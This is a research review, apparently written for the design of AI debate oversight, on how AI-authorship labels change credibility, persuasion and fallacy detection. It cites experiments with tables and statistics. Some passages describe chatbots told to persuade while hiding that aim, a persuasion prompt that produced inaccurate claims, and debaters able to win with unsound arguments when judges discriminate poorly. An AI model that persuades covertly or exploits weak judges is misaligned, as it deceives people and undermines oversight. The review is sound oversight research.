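*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested factual messages, which are more like a debater's arguments. In December 2024, the team showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the Instagram account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The posts covered melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss, and to the team's knowledge none was AI-generated. Some participants read that AI had generated or edited the posts, some read that it hadn't, and others read nothing about AI. Disclosing AI use lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

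Compared with disclosing AI use, saying nothing raised credibility by 0.16 points and denying AI use raised it by 0.23. Saying nothing therefore produced about 70% of the increase that denial did, much as in the advice experiment. Here too, readers given no label seem to have assumed a human author, since they showed little sign of suspecting AI. Both experiments fit aversion to AI better than favoritism toward humans, but they fit equally well with the explanation that readers given no label guessed a person was responsible.

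Long and colleagues also tested what people learned. Each post came with two multiple-choice questions about information visible in the image, and participants averaged 6.3 correct answers out of 8. They report a 17% loss from disclosure, but the underlying regression suggests that this is a drop in the *odds* of a correct answer. At this level of accuracy, that is about 3 percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. Distraction by the disclosure badge itself probably doesn't explain the loss, because a similar badge denying AI use had no such effect.

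Even a small loss of learning matters for debate, because a judge who takes in less of both arguments is in effect discounting the evidence. Labeling both sides doesn't cancel this effect. The result also counts against the idea that AI labels make people read more closely, at least when nobody has asked them to look for mistakes.

People whose task is to find mistakes may react differently. In *Human or machine?*, an experiment on correcting translations, participants averaged 7.48 revisions to texts labeled as AI work and 6.35 to those labeled as human work. They also rated the AI-labeled texts lower for quality, at 12.35 out of 15 compared with 13.67. A debate judge is arguably closer to these editors than to someone glancing at a health post. But the higher count doesn't show that the extra revisions improved the texts.

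The exact wording of a label may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "generated by AI" and "edited by AI". Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced" ones. Protocol designers can't make much use of the milder terms anyway, because an AI debater writes the entire argument.

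Leaving out the label also carries a risk. Long and colleagues had one group read the posts and then told them that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI without disclosing it. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had known about the AI from the start. Judges who discovered that researchers had hidden the source of an argument might likewise lose trust in the researchers. However, the CDC scenario involved a public scandal, not an experiment with a planned explanation at the end.

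### Pooled estimates

Reviews that combine many experiments give more stable estimates, although most of them cover news. *Automated Journalism*, an early meta-analysis of 12 studies, compared human-written news with automated news, much of it generated by software from structured data. Readers found the two equally credible, but found the human articles slightly better in quality and far more readable. GPT-4 had clearly overcome this disadvantage by the time of the advice experiments.

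Two later meta-analyses focused on who readers *thought* had written the news. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, combined 30 experiments and found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found a small but statistically significant penalty for AI-labeled news in the credibility of both the message and its source.

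Two studies conflict on whether the AI label lowers ratings more when an AI really wrote the text, as it does in an AI debate. Kim and colleagues found a larger credibility penalty for articles written by people, while Wang and Huang found a larger penalty on general evaluations of news written by a machine. The results may conflict because the studies measured different outcomes. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, switching from the human to the AI label lowered ratings by 0.22 points for AI texts and 0.12 for human texts, but the difference between these drops was not significant.

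Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies without pooling the data and found no consistent penalty. Most comparisons showed no significant difference between AI and human news. This is compatible with both meta-analyses, because pooling can reveal an effect that is too small for most individual experiments to detect. If an AI label lowered credibility by 0.15 standard deviations, for example, an experiment with 100 people per group would have less than a one-in-five chance of a significant result.

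The penalty has proved persistent in creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated poems and stories lower when they thought an AI had written or helped write them. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's business school. Raj and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of perceived authenticity, which readers naturally value in a poem but which has little bearing on whether a factual claim is true, such as the claim that Concorde entered service in 1976.

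*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) gives the broadest pooled estimate, combining 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favorably than to a human doing the same thing (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). This is close to the label effects that Festor and colleagues and Long and colleagues found, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the estimate covers reactions to all kinds of AI, including robots and recommendation algorithms. The results also vary so widely that a new experiment's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 1.20 standard deviations against AI to 0.78 in its favor.

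Some of that variation follows a pattern that matters for oversight:

- When the human alternative was an expert, the average penalty was 0.27. When it was a non-expert, there was no penalty.
- When each participant responded to both a human and an AI, the penalty was 0.38. When each responded to only one, it was 0.19.
- For judgments of performance or competence in the most recent period, from 2020 on, there was essentially no penalty.

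A penalty is therefore most likely when a judge compares an AI's argument with a human expert's, and least likely when a judge reads only AI arguments and assesses whether they are right. *Not all AI is created equal* also reports that effects are smaller in more realistic experiments. However, these findings come from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways, and few of the experiments involved anything like a debate.

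### From a rating to a verdict

A lower rating changes a judge's choice only if it changes which argument is rated higher. Festor and colleagues' second experiment gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. Suppose a judge rates one AI argument and one human argument and picks the one with the higher rating. Suppose the two ratings vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the AI argument is rated 0.53 higher on average, the judge picks it about 65% of the time. Correct labels reduce this difference by 0.26, so the judge picks the AI argument about 58% of the time.

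That is a shift of about 0.3 in log-odds, close to the 0.28 calculated from Haverals and Martin's literary comparison. With this shift, the AI would win about 7 fewer contests in every 100 but would still win most of them. The real effect could be larger, because Festor and colleagues' participants each saw only one kind of label, and the pooled results suggest that the penalty is larger when people see both.

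Labels may also lower people's opinion of something more than they change what people do. In the second of two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced the credibility of AI-generated images by 0.34 standard deviations, but people's stated willingness to share them by only 0.11. Long and colleagues found no difference in how often people clicked through for more information, although few clicked at all. For text, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that an AI label made almost no difference to how much a message persuaded readers.

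A low rating may partly reflect the judge's opinion of the author. *LLM or Human?* describes an experiment by Rae in which people trusted a text just as much when they believed its writer had used AI, but thought the writer less qualified and less hardworking. A judge could likewise have a low opinion of an AI debater and still accept its answer. An experimenter who asked only how good the debater was would then record a penalty for the AI label, even though the label had not changed the judge's verdict.

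A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a worse judgment, because a judge should mark down a misleading argument. The experiments on advice and on CDC posts couldn't test whether participants did this, since they included no false answers to reject. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about an experiment on science posts, reports that labels made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. Average credibility across all the posts could therefore have stayed the same while readers got worse at telling true posts from false ones.

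## Estimating the effect on what people come to believe

Attitude change, the difference between a person's stated view before and after an argument, is closer to a judge's verdict than a rating of the text is. In most experiments that measure it, one source argues one side of a policy question that has no right answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They can show how much a label changes people's views, but usually not whether it moves those views toward the truth.

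### Written messages with three labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. They chose issues that people seldom argue about so that the messages would have a fair chance of changing minds. They also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

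Only the label varied among the three groups. One group read that the information came from an expert AI model trained in American policy, another read that it came from a human policy expert with the same training, and the third read only that it was "information".

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, they moved views 1.04 points less than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than with no label (interval from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference is statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

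The paper's title is slightly stronger than these numbers support. The best estimate is that replacing the human label with the AI label reduces a message's effect by about a tenth, and the interval extends to a reduction of about 30%. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small difference. They had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 points.

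Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. When the team excluded those who didn't believe it, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (interval −3.74 to 0.10), just short of statistical significance. However, people decide whether to believe a label partly from the message, and the team excluded 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. The remaining groups may therefore differ in ways other than the label.

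The unlabeled group makes this experiment more informative than many others. When asked who had written the message, 39% of these readers said a human, 31% said an AI and the rest were unsure. This suggests that without the label, most readers would not have thought an AI wrote it. If believing in an AI author made people much harder to persuade, readers who saw the AI label should have changed their views noticeably less than the unlabeled group, but they did not.

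The word "expert" complicates the comparison because both labels claimed expertise and the unlabeled message did not. If readers marked a message down by three points for coming from an AI and up by three for coming from an expert, the two effects would cancel and the AI label would appear to have no effect. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a claim of expertise may influence readers more when it describes a human than when it describes an AI. A protocol that introduces its debaters simply as "AI systems" uses a label that this experiment didn't test.

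Among older people, however, the AI label reduced attitude change by 3.13 points compared with the human label (interval −5.80 to −0.46), about a third of the average effect of a message. Age was one of five characteristics the team examined, and the result only just remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044). Researchers therefore have reason to record judges' ages, but not yet to choose younger judges.

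All these data come from a 2024 online panel whose members were relatively familiar with AI text. The messages were also sober and factual, which may have given readers little reason to think about the author.

### An AI label on an obvious chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a fixed position. The team chose issues on which people had been fairly persuadable in an earlier study. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and was told to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their attitudes from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

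One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group was shown a card for at least ten seconds stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's purpose and instructions added. The server running the chatbot received no information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the group.

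Attitudes shifted 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with the AI label. Adjusting for people's initial attitudes reduces the difference to 0.06 points.

An ordinary significance test of a difference that small is used to check whether the data are inconsistent with the label having no effect. A small or noisy experiment will often give a nonsignificant result even when the label does have an effect, so such a result can mean either that the label did little or that the experiment was too weak to tell.

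Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction. They then ran two tests:

1. The first starts from the assumption that the label lowers persuasion by 3.7 points or more.
2. The second starts from the assumption that it raises persuasion by 3.7 points or more.

If the data contradict both assumptions, the effect must lie between the limits. The estimate of 0.06 had a standard error of 1.23, so it was about 3.1 standard errors above the lower limit of −3.7 and about 3.0 below the upper one. Each test requires about 1.64 at the usual 5% level, so the data contradict both assumptions.

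A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The effect passes if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the limits, and here the interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

The usefulness of this conclusion depends on the equivalence limit of 3.7 points, which corresponds to 0.15 standard deviations in a pilot study. That limit is 29% of the shift in the unlabeled group, so a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence could in principle have counted as "equivalent" to no label. The actual interval is narrower, and the effect would have passed with a limit as small as 2.1 points, or about a sixth of the unlabeled shift.

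The same check can be applied to the policy messages, although Gallegos and colleagues set no such limits in advance. Their figures imply a 90% interval from about −2.6 to 0.5 points for the AI label compared with the human label, and from about −1.4 to 1.7 points compared with no label. Both intervals are within 3 points of zero, and the team designed its experiment to detect a 3-point difference.

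A more serious limit on the chatbot result is that almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, so the label added little to what they knew. At the end, 98% of the unlabeled group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in each of the other groups. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group even remembered an AI label that they had never seen. The label was easy to notice, and almost 98% of those who saw it recalled it.

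The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prominent AI label changes judges' minds little or not at all when they can already tell that an AI is arguing with them. It provides no evidence of how the same judges would have reacted if they had believed a person was writing to them, because almost none of them believed that.

### Conversations with a supposed human

To estimate this effect, researchers have to convince people that an AI is human. Two teams did this in experiments where an AI argued against participants' questionable beliefs, and they got different results.

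Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The label made no significant difference, and neither did instructing the model to write more like a person.

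This null result is useful but weaker than it may seem, because "expert" doesn't explicitly mean a human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. If that last group divided in the same proportions, about two-thirds of the expert group believed their partner was human. Any effect of that belief would then appear only about two-thirds as large as it really is.

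Participants also dropped out more often when they expected an expert (47.5%) than when they expected an AI (42.7%). The result still held when the team assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favor of a model without label or style effects. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. The rejected model contained the label, the writing style and all their interactions with the type of belief, and the comparison penalizes every term that adds nothing. The result is strong evidence against including all of those terms together, but it doesn't show that the label's effect is below 2 points, or below any other limit that a protocol designer might set.

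Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to help because people might feel less threatened, and less worried about losing face, if no person was correcting them. Lu and Tormala's research gave some grounds for this. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that attributing information to AI could make people more receptive to opposing opinions and less defensive about them. Tormala cautions that this could help misinformation spread, because the finding doesn't depend on whether the information is accurate. People can also be receptive to a view without adopting it.

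The 554 participants in the final sample came from the United States and the United Kingdom, held negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human identities believable, the team added backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group talked with the AI about their experiences with the fire department.

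Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and rose by about 1 point in the control group. It fell by 5.88 points more with the human label than with the AI label (interval 2.58 to 9.17). The team had predicted the opposite when it registered the study, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result. The human label also brought more people below the midpoint of the scale (18% compared with 12%), but this difference was not significant.

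The size of the effect is less certain than its interval implies. The team removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group, but didn't apply a comparable test to the AI-label group. If the 87 had stayed and changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, the gap between the labels would have been about 4 points instead of 5.9. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, it would have been 1.7. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the more gullible participants. They found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they excluded and those they kept. The two groups did differ in gender, but controlling for that didn't remove the effect.

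The human label also came with a backstory, such as being a journalist training to discuss complicated topics, which gave the conversation an innocent purpose. Participants rated the supposedly human partner as more neutral, and in the team's analysis this accounted for much of the extra persuasion. Ballot and colleagues ask whether the difference arose because the AI seemed less neutral than usual or because their invented humans seemed more neutral than usual. Some of the apparent aversion to AI may therefore be trust in a trainee with no obvious agenda.

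They offer two explanations for the conflict with the earlier experiment. Health may matter more to people personally, and attitudes toward chatbots may have become more negative since then. Both are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because many people in the earlier study doubted their "expert". Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more when a human expert appeared to have written them. The later result went in the same direction.

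A debate judge has less reason to be defensive than someone whose beliefs about a pandemic are being challenged, so the COVID-19 result is probably most relevant to a judge who starts with a firm and mistaken view.

*On the Trust Towards LLMs and Peers as Debate Partners* (2026), a conference paper, is a closer match in format. In the study, 117 students in higher education debated with an LLM whether university cafeterias should have to serve only vegan meals. The researchers labeled the partner as either a fellow student or an LLM, and controlled one of its key counterarguments. Students trusted the supposed peer more. The abstract gives no result for persuasion, so this is further evidence that labels affect opinions of the speaker, but not evidence that they affect opinions of the question.

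### Why guesses about the author can mislead

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social questions against either GPT-4 or another person, then asked them who they thought their opponent was. People who thought they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with the opponent (interval 3% to 83%), which at first seems to suggest that AI labels make arguments more persuasive.

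Participants formed these beliefs during the debate rather than being assigned them at random, and reported them afterward along with their final opinion. Salvi and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction. People may concede more easily to a machine because no person sees them lose, or they may hear an unusually good argument and conclude that only an AI could have produced it.

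The second explanation could easily produce the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose beliefs about the opponent have no effect on persuasion. Half of the debates contain strong arguments, which persuade 60% of people, and the other half contain weak arguments, which persuade 30%. Suppose also that 70% of people who hear strong arguments guess that the opponent is an AI, compared with 45% of people who hear weak ones. Then 48% of the people who guessed "AI" were persuaded, compared with 41% of those who guessed "human". The odds of being persuaded are about 37% higher for those who guessed "AI", which happens to match the real figure.

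The same caution applies to any oversight experiment that asks judges at the end whether they thought a debater was an AI and then compares the verdicts of those who did and didn't. The judges' answers show whether the label could tell them anything they didn't already believe, but they can't be used to measure the label's effect.

### Information about purpose and bias

The third group in the British chatbot experiment saw a warning as well as an AI label. Their card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and disclosed that the chatbot had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade. The banner shown during the conversation repeated the warning.

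Attitudes in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The additional information reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. Only 79% of the group remembered the warning afterwards, so the effect would probably be larger among people who took it in.

People in this group also resisted more actively. They reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads, and 15.5% openly disagreed with it in their messages, compared with about 7% in the other groups. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but not significantly more annoying, and on average they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

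Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of the warning's parts, because it revealed the position, the method and the order to conceal the goal together. Learning about the concealment may have caused much of the effect. In a debate, each side openly tries to win. A judge who understands the rules already has part of this information, so telling that judge about the debater's purpose might have a smaller effect than it had here. The section "Choosing what to tell judges and testing the choice" covers a related instruction, a warning that a debater may be defending a falsehood.

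Whether such resistance improves judgment depends on what people are resisting. The British experiment can't show whether it did, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that in the study they took their persuasion prompt from, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. Some skepticism toward a chatbot prompted this way would therefore be healthy.

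In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), by contrast, the AI defended the view held by most academic economists. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six common misconceptions about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, had three rounds to persuade each person of the economists' view, with instructions to remain truthful. Everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so the experiment varied only what else they were told about it.

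*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a preprint of the study, gives the wording of the warnings. One group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" on complex or contested issues. Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A third read the same claim along with facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party. A control group read nothing.

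The results on a scale from 0 to 4 were:

| Information before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception | Loss of persuasion compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General warning about bias | About 1.17 | About 2%, not significant |
| Bias toward the opposing party | 0.93 | 23% (interval 9% to 35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (interval 16% to 40%) |

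The strongest warning also reduced complete reversals, though most of the AI's influence remained. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one.

The general warning, the one most like an ordinary AI disclaimer, had almost no effect. The standard error in the preprint implies an interval from a 17% loss of persuasion to a 12% gain. As in the British experiment, people responded strongly to a specific reason for suspicion but only slightly to a reminder of something they vaguely knew.

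DiGiuseppe and Robison also compared transcripts to see how people resisted. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had become dismissive or stopped making an effort. The chatbot was defending the economists' consensus, so the extra arguing left people, on average, further from it. Oversight needs closer scrutiny, but judges who argue more do not necessarily find more real mistakes.

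Unlike general distrust of AI, political suspicion could affect the two sides of a debate between AIs unequally. A judge who believes that AI systems lean left would discount the debater whose answer sounds left-wing more than the other, even though both carry the same label. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments had two opposing AIs. Experimenters could easily test it by including politically charged questions in a debate experiment, but they would not see the problem if they avoided such questions.

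### How labels compare with the arguments themselves

The effects of labels look small compared with the effects of what the AI writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people competed to change strangers' views on British policy. On a scale that again ran from 0 to 100, the AI moved participants' attitudes 8.2 points more than crowd workers did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It beat elite competitive debaters, several of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had spent an average of eight paid hours on research.

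The team didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. It also didn't ask them to guess, since most took part in several conversations and the question might have influenced the later ones. Explicit labels therefore couldn't have affected the comparison, but participants' own guesses could have. If people marked down partners who seemed artificial, the AI won despite that.

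Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the team restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it persuaded people 4.2 points less and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The restriction also made the AI seem more human, but that evidently didn't make up for the lost material.

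Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

By these figures, limiting the length and pace of an AI's messages changed attitudes about four times as much as Gallegos and colleagues' best estimate for replacing a human label with an AI label. The two numbers come from different countries and settings, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that protocol designers should consider message length and pace before labels. Carro and colleagues, for example, limited their debaters to 100 words a turn, which probably influenced their judges more than labeling the debaters as AI would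 have.

A word limit applies to both debaters, so some of its effect on belief will cancel out, as would some of the effect of a label applied to both. But the limit could still favor the false answer if the true one takes longer to explain. An experiment on labels should hold length constant, because if an AI debater writes 300 words and a human debater writes 50, the extra material could easily affect belief much more than the label does.

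### The effects that remain possible

Putting the main results on a common scale shows what the experiments have ruled out. All of them measured attitudes or confidence from 0 to 100, and negative numbers mean that the first condition persuaded people less:

| Comparison | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label, written messages (Gallegos and colleagues) | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
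| AI label against no label, chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 0.1 | −2.4 to 2.5 |
| AI label against human label, written messages (Gallegos and colleagues) | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| AI label against human label, COVID-19 conspiracy theories (Ballot and colleagues) | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |
| AI label with purpose and instructions against AI label alone (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | −6.8 | −9.3 to −4.4 |

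For the interval in the second row, the 95% version is slightly wider than the 90% version that the equivalence test uses.

Adding an AI label where there was none could still raise or lower persuasion by about 2 points, roughly a fifth of the total shift in each experiment. Larger average effects are unlikely in settings like these. Telling people that the speaker is an AI rather than a human could have a much larger effect. It might reduce persuasion by almost nothing for a policy message, but by as much as 9 points in a conversation about a strongly held belief. This comparison applies to judges only if a protocol mixes human and AI arguments, or if the judges had assumed that a person was writing.

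If a judge reports confidence in an answer from 0 to 100 and accepts it above 50, a shift of 2 points changes the verdict only when the judge would otherwise have ended within 2 points of 50. If final confidence is spread evenly over the scale, a 2-point shift changes about 2% of verdicts and a 6-point shift changes about 6%. Debates on difficult questions may leave more judges near 50, in which case the same shifts would change more verdicts.

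Near the middle of the scale, 2 points is about 0.08 in log-odds and 6 points is about 0.24. The text-preference experiments by Haverals and Martin and by Zhu and colleagues implied label effects of 0.28 and 0.67. A designer who relied on those experiments would expect an AI label to affect verdicts considerably more than it seems to affect beliefs, at least when judges already suspect that the author is an AI.

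## Checking whether a label helps judges catch bad reasoning

An AI label that leaves average persuasion unchanged could still make judges better or worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge the same 100 arguments, 50 sound and 50 unsound, and each accepts 60. Anna accepts 45 of the sound arguments and 15 of the unsound ones, so she is right about 80 of the 100. Ben accepts 30 of each and is right about 50, no better than chance. An experiment that recorded only how many arguments each judge accepted would find no difference.

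Anna is better than Ben at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, an ability called discrimination. Oversight depends on this ability because an AI trained on Anna's verdicts would win three times as often with sound arguments as with unsound ones. An AI trained on Ben's verdicts would gain nothing from arguing soundly.

If an AI label made Anna more suspicious in general, and she rejected as many additional sound arguments as unsound ones, her accuracy would not change, as in balanced consultancy. If the label led her to reject ten more unsound arguments and no more sound ones, she would judge 90 arguments correctly. To distinguish these cases, an experiment has to include both sound and unsound arguments, and the experimenter has to know which are which. Few of the experiments on ratings and attitude change met these conditions.

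### Five labels on the same comments

*Label Over Logic*, by Nahar and colleagues, describes an experiment on whether labeling an argument as AI-generated helps people catch bad reasoning. In January 2026, the team recruited 505 American adults online and showed each 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, with two examples of each of eight types, such as the slippery slope, the hasty generalization and the appeal to tradition. One commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each headline came with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others, so differences between topics can't explain the results.

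The team randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 100. Four of the groups read that all the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the fifth read nothing about authorship. In reality, people had written all the comments with help from an AI. Participants rated how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 to 5, and how confident they were in that rating. The average ratings of logical accuracy were:

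| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Participants rated sound comments about the same under every label. The labels mattered only for fallacious comments, which scored almost a point higher with the human label than with no label. This reduced the gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments by about 70%.

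The label "Human with AI assistance" made readers almost exactly as lenient, but "AI with human assistance" did not. When the team asked participants how they thought the comments had been written, many took the first label to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and the second to mean that a person had checked an AI's. Readers seem to have been more lenient when they thought the ideas came from a person.

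With the AI label, by contrast, readers rated fallacious comments about the same as with no label. Their ratings were 0.13 points higher with the label, and the reported test statistics imply a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.30, so any increase in strictness was probably very small. The gap in ratings between sound and fallacious comments was 0.19 points smaller with the AI label (interval roughly 0.05 to 0.33, before any correction for multiple comparisons). If the label affected readers' ability to tell sound comments from fallacious ones at all, it probably made them slightly worse at it.

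These gaps could affect verdicts, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a judge rates one sound and one fallacious comment and picks the higher-rated one. If individual ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is an assumed figure, the judge would pick the sound comment about 81% of the time with no label, 77% with the AI label and 60% with the human label.

In a debate between an AI and a human, the judge could therefore catch the AI's bad reasoning more easily than the human's, an imbalance that average ratings would not reveal. The human's sound argument leads the AI's fallacious one by 1.24 points (3.77 against 2.53), while the AI's sound argument leads the human's fallacious one by only 0.46 (3.81 against 3.35). This is an extrapolation, since no participant saw both labels. A direct comparison might widen this difference or prompt readers to treat both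 sides alike.

### Why readers without a label were strict

The results for the group that saw no label are harder to explain. In the experiments on advice and health posts, readers who saw no label seemed to assume that a person was responsible. If Nahar and colleagues' no-label group had assumed the same, and had reacted as others did to the human label, they should have been lenient. If some had guessed a human and others an AI, their average rating of fallacious comments should have fallen between 2.53 and 3.35. It was 2.40, slightly below that range.

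Perhaps being told that a human wrote the comments reassures readers in a way that assuming it does not. Readers may also become wary when nobody tells them the source. Participants ranked undisclosed authorship last and also trusted the undisclosed commenter least, with a rating of 2.83 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for an AI and 3.69 for a human. Neither explanation has direct support, but under either one, a protocol without labels may not be equivalent to one in which judges believe they are reading a person's work.

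### Reading time and confidence

Participants in the two lenient groups, where the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance", took an average of 25 minutes and 5 seconds, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds in the other three groups. If the whole difference came from the comments, it amounts to six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues take the shorter times as a sign that readers used the label as a shortcut. Leniency could also explain them, because a reader who notices nothing wrong has less to think about.

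Eye-tracking offers some support for the shortcut explanation. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without medical training read 12 answers to health questions. They looked more often at the label when an answer was labeled as human-written, and more often at the answer when it was labeled as AI-generated. They also trusted the human-labeled answers slightly more (3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.67).

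The experiment did not test whether the extra looks at the text helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It also had no unlabeled group, so the AI label may have encouraged reading or the human label may have discouraged it. The fallacy experiment points to the second possibility, since its unlabeled readers were at least as strict as those who saw the AI label. An AI label may therefore add little scrutiny from readers who are already paying attention, which would limit one of the ways a label could change a verdict.

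Confidence did not indicate which readers were judging badly. Readers who saw the human label had an average confidence of 3.79 out of 5 when rating fallacious comments and 3.78 when rating sound ones. Only the unlabeled group was significantly less confident about fallacious comments, by just 0.11 points. An overseer who reviewed only the cases where judges reported low confidence would not have noticed the human label's effect.

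### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The effect is unusually large. Nahar and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a small interaction between the label and the presence of a fallacy, with a Cohen's f (a standard measure of effect size) of 0.1. Their result corresponds to about 0.89, which means the label a participant saw accounted for 44% of the variation among participants in how far they separated sound comments from fallacious ones.

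Part of this comes from the design, because each person rated 16 comments of each kind, and averaging them removes much of the noise that usually makes effects look small. But the raw difference is also large. Switching from the AI label to the human label raised ratings of fallacious comments by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The same switch raised ratings of advice by 0.17 points in Festor and colleagues' first experiment, which also used a five-point scale.

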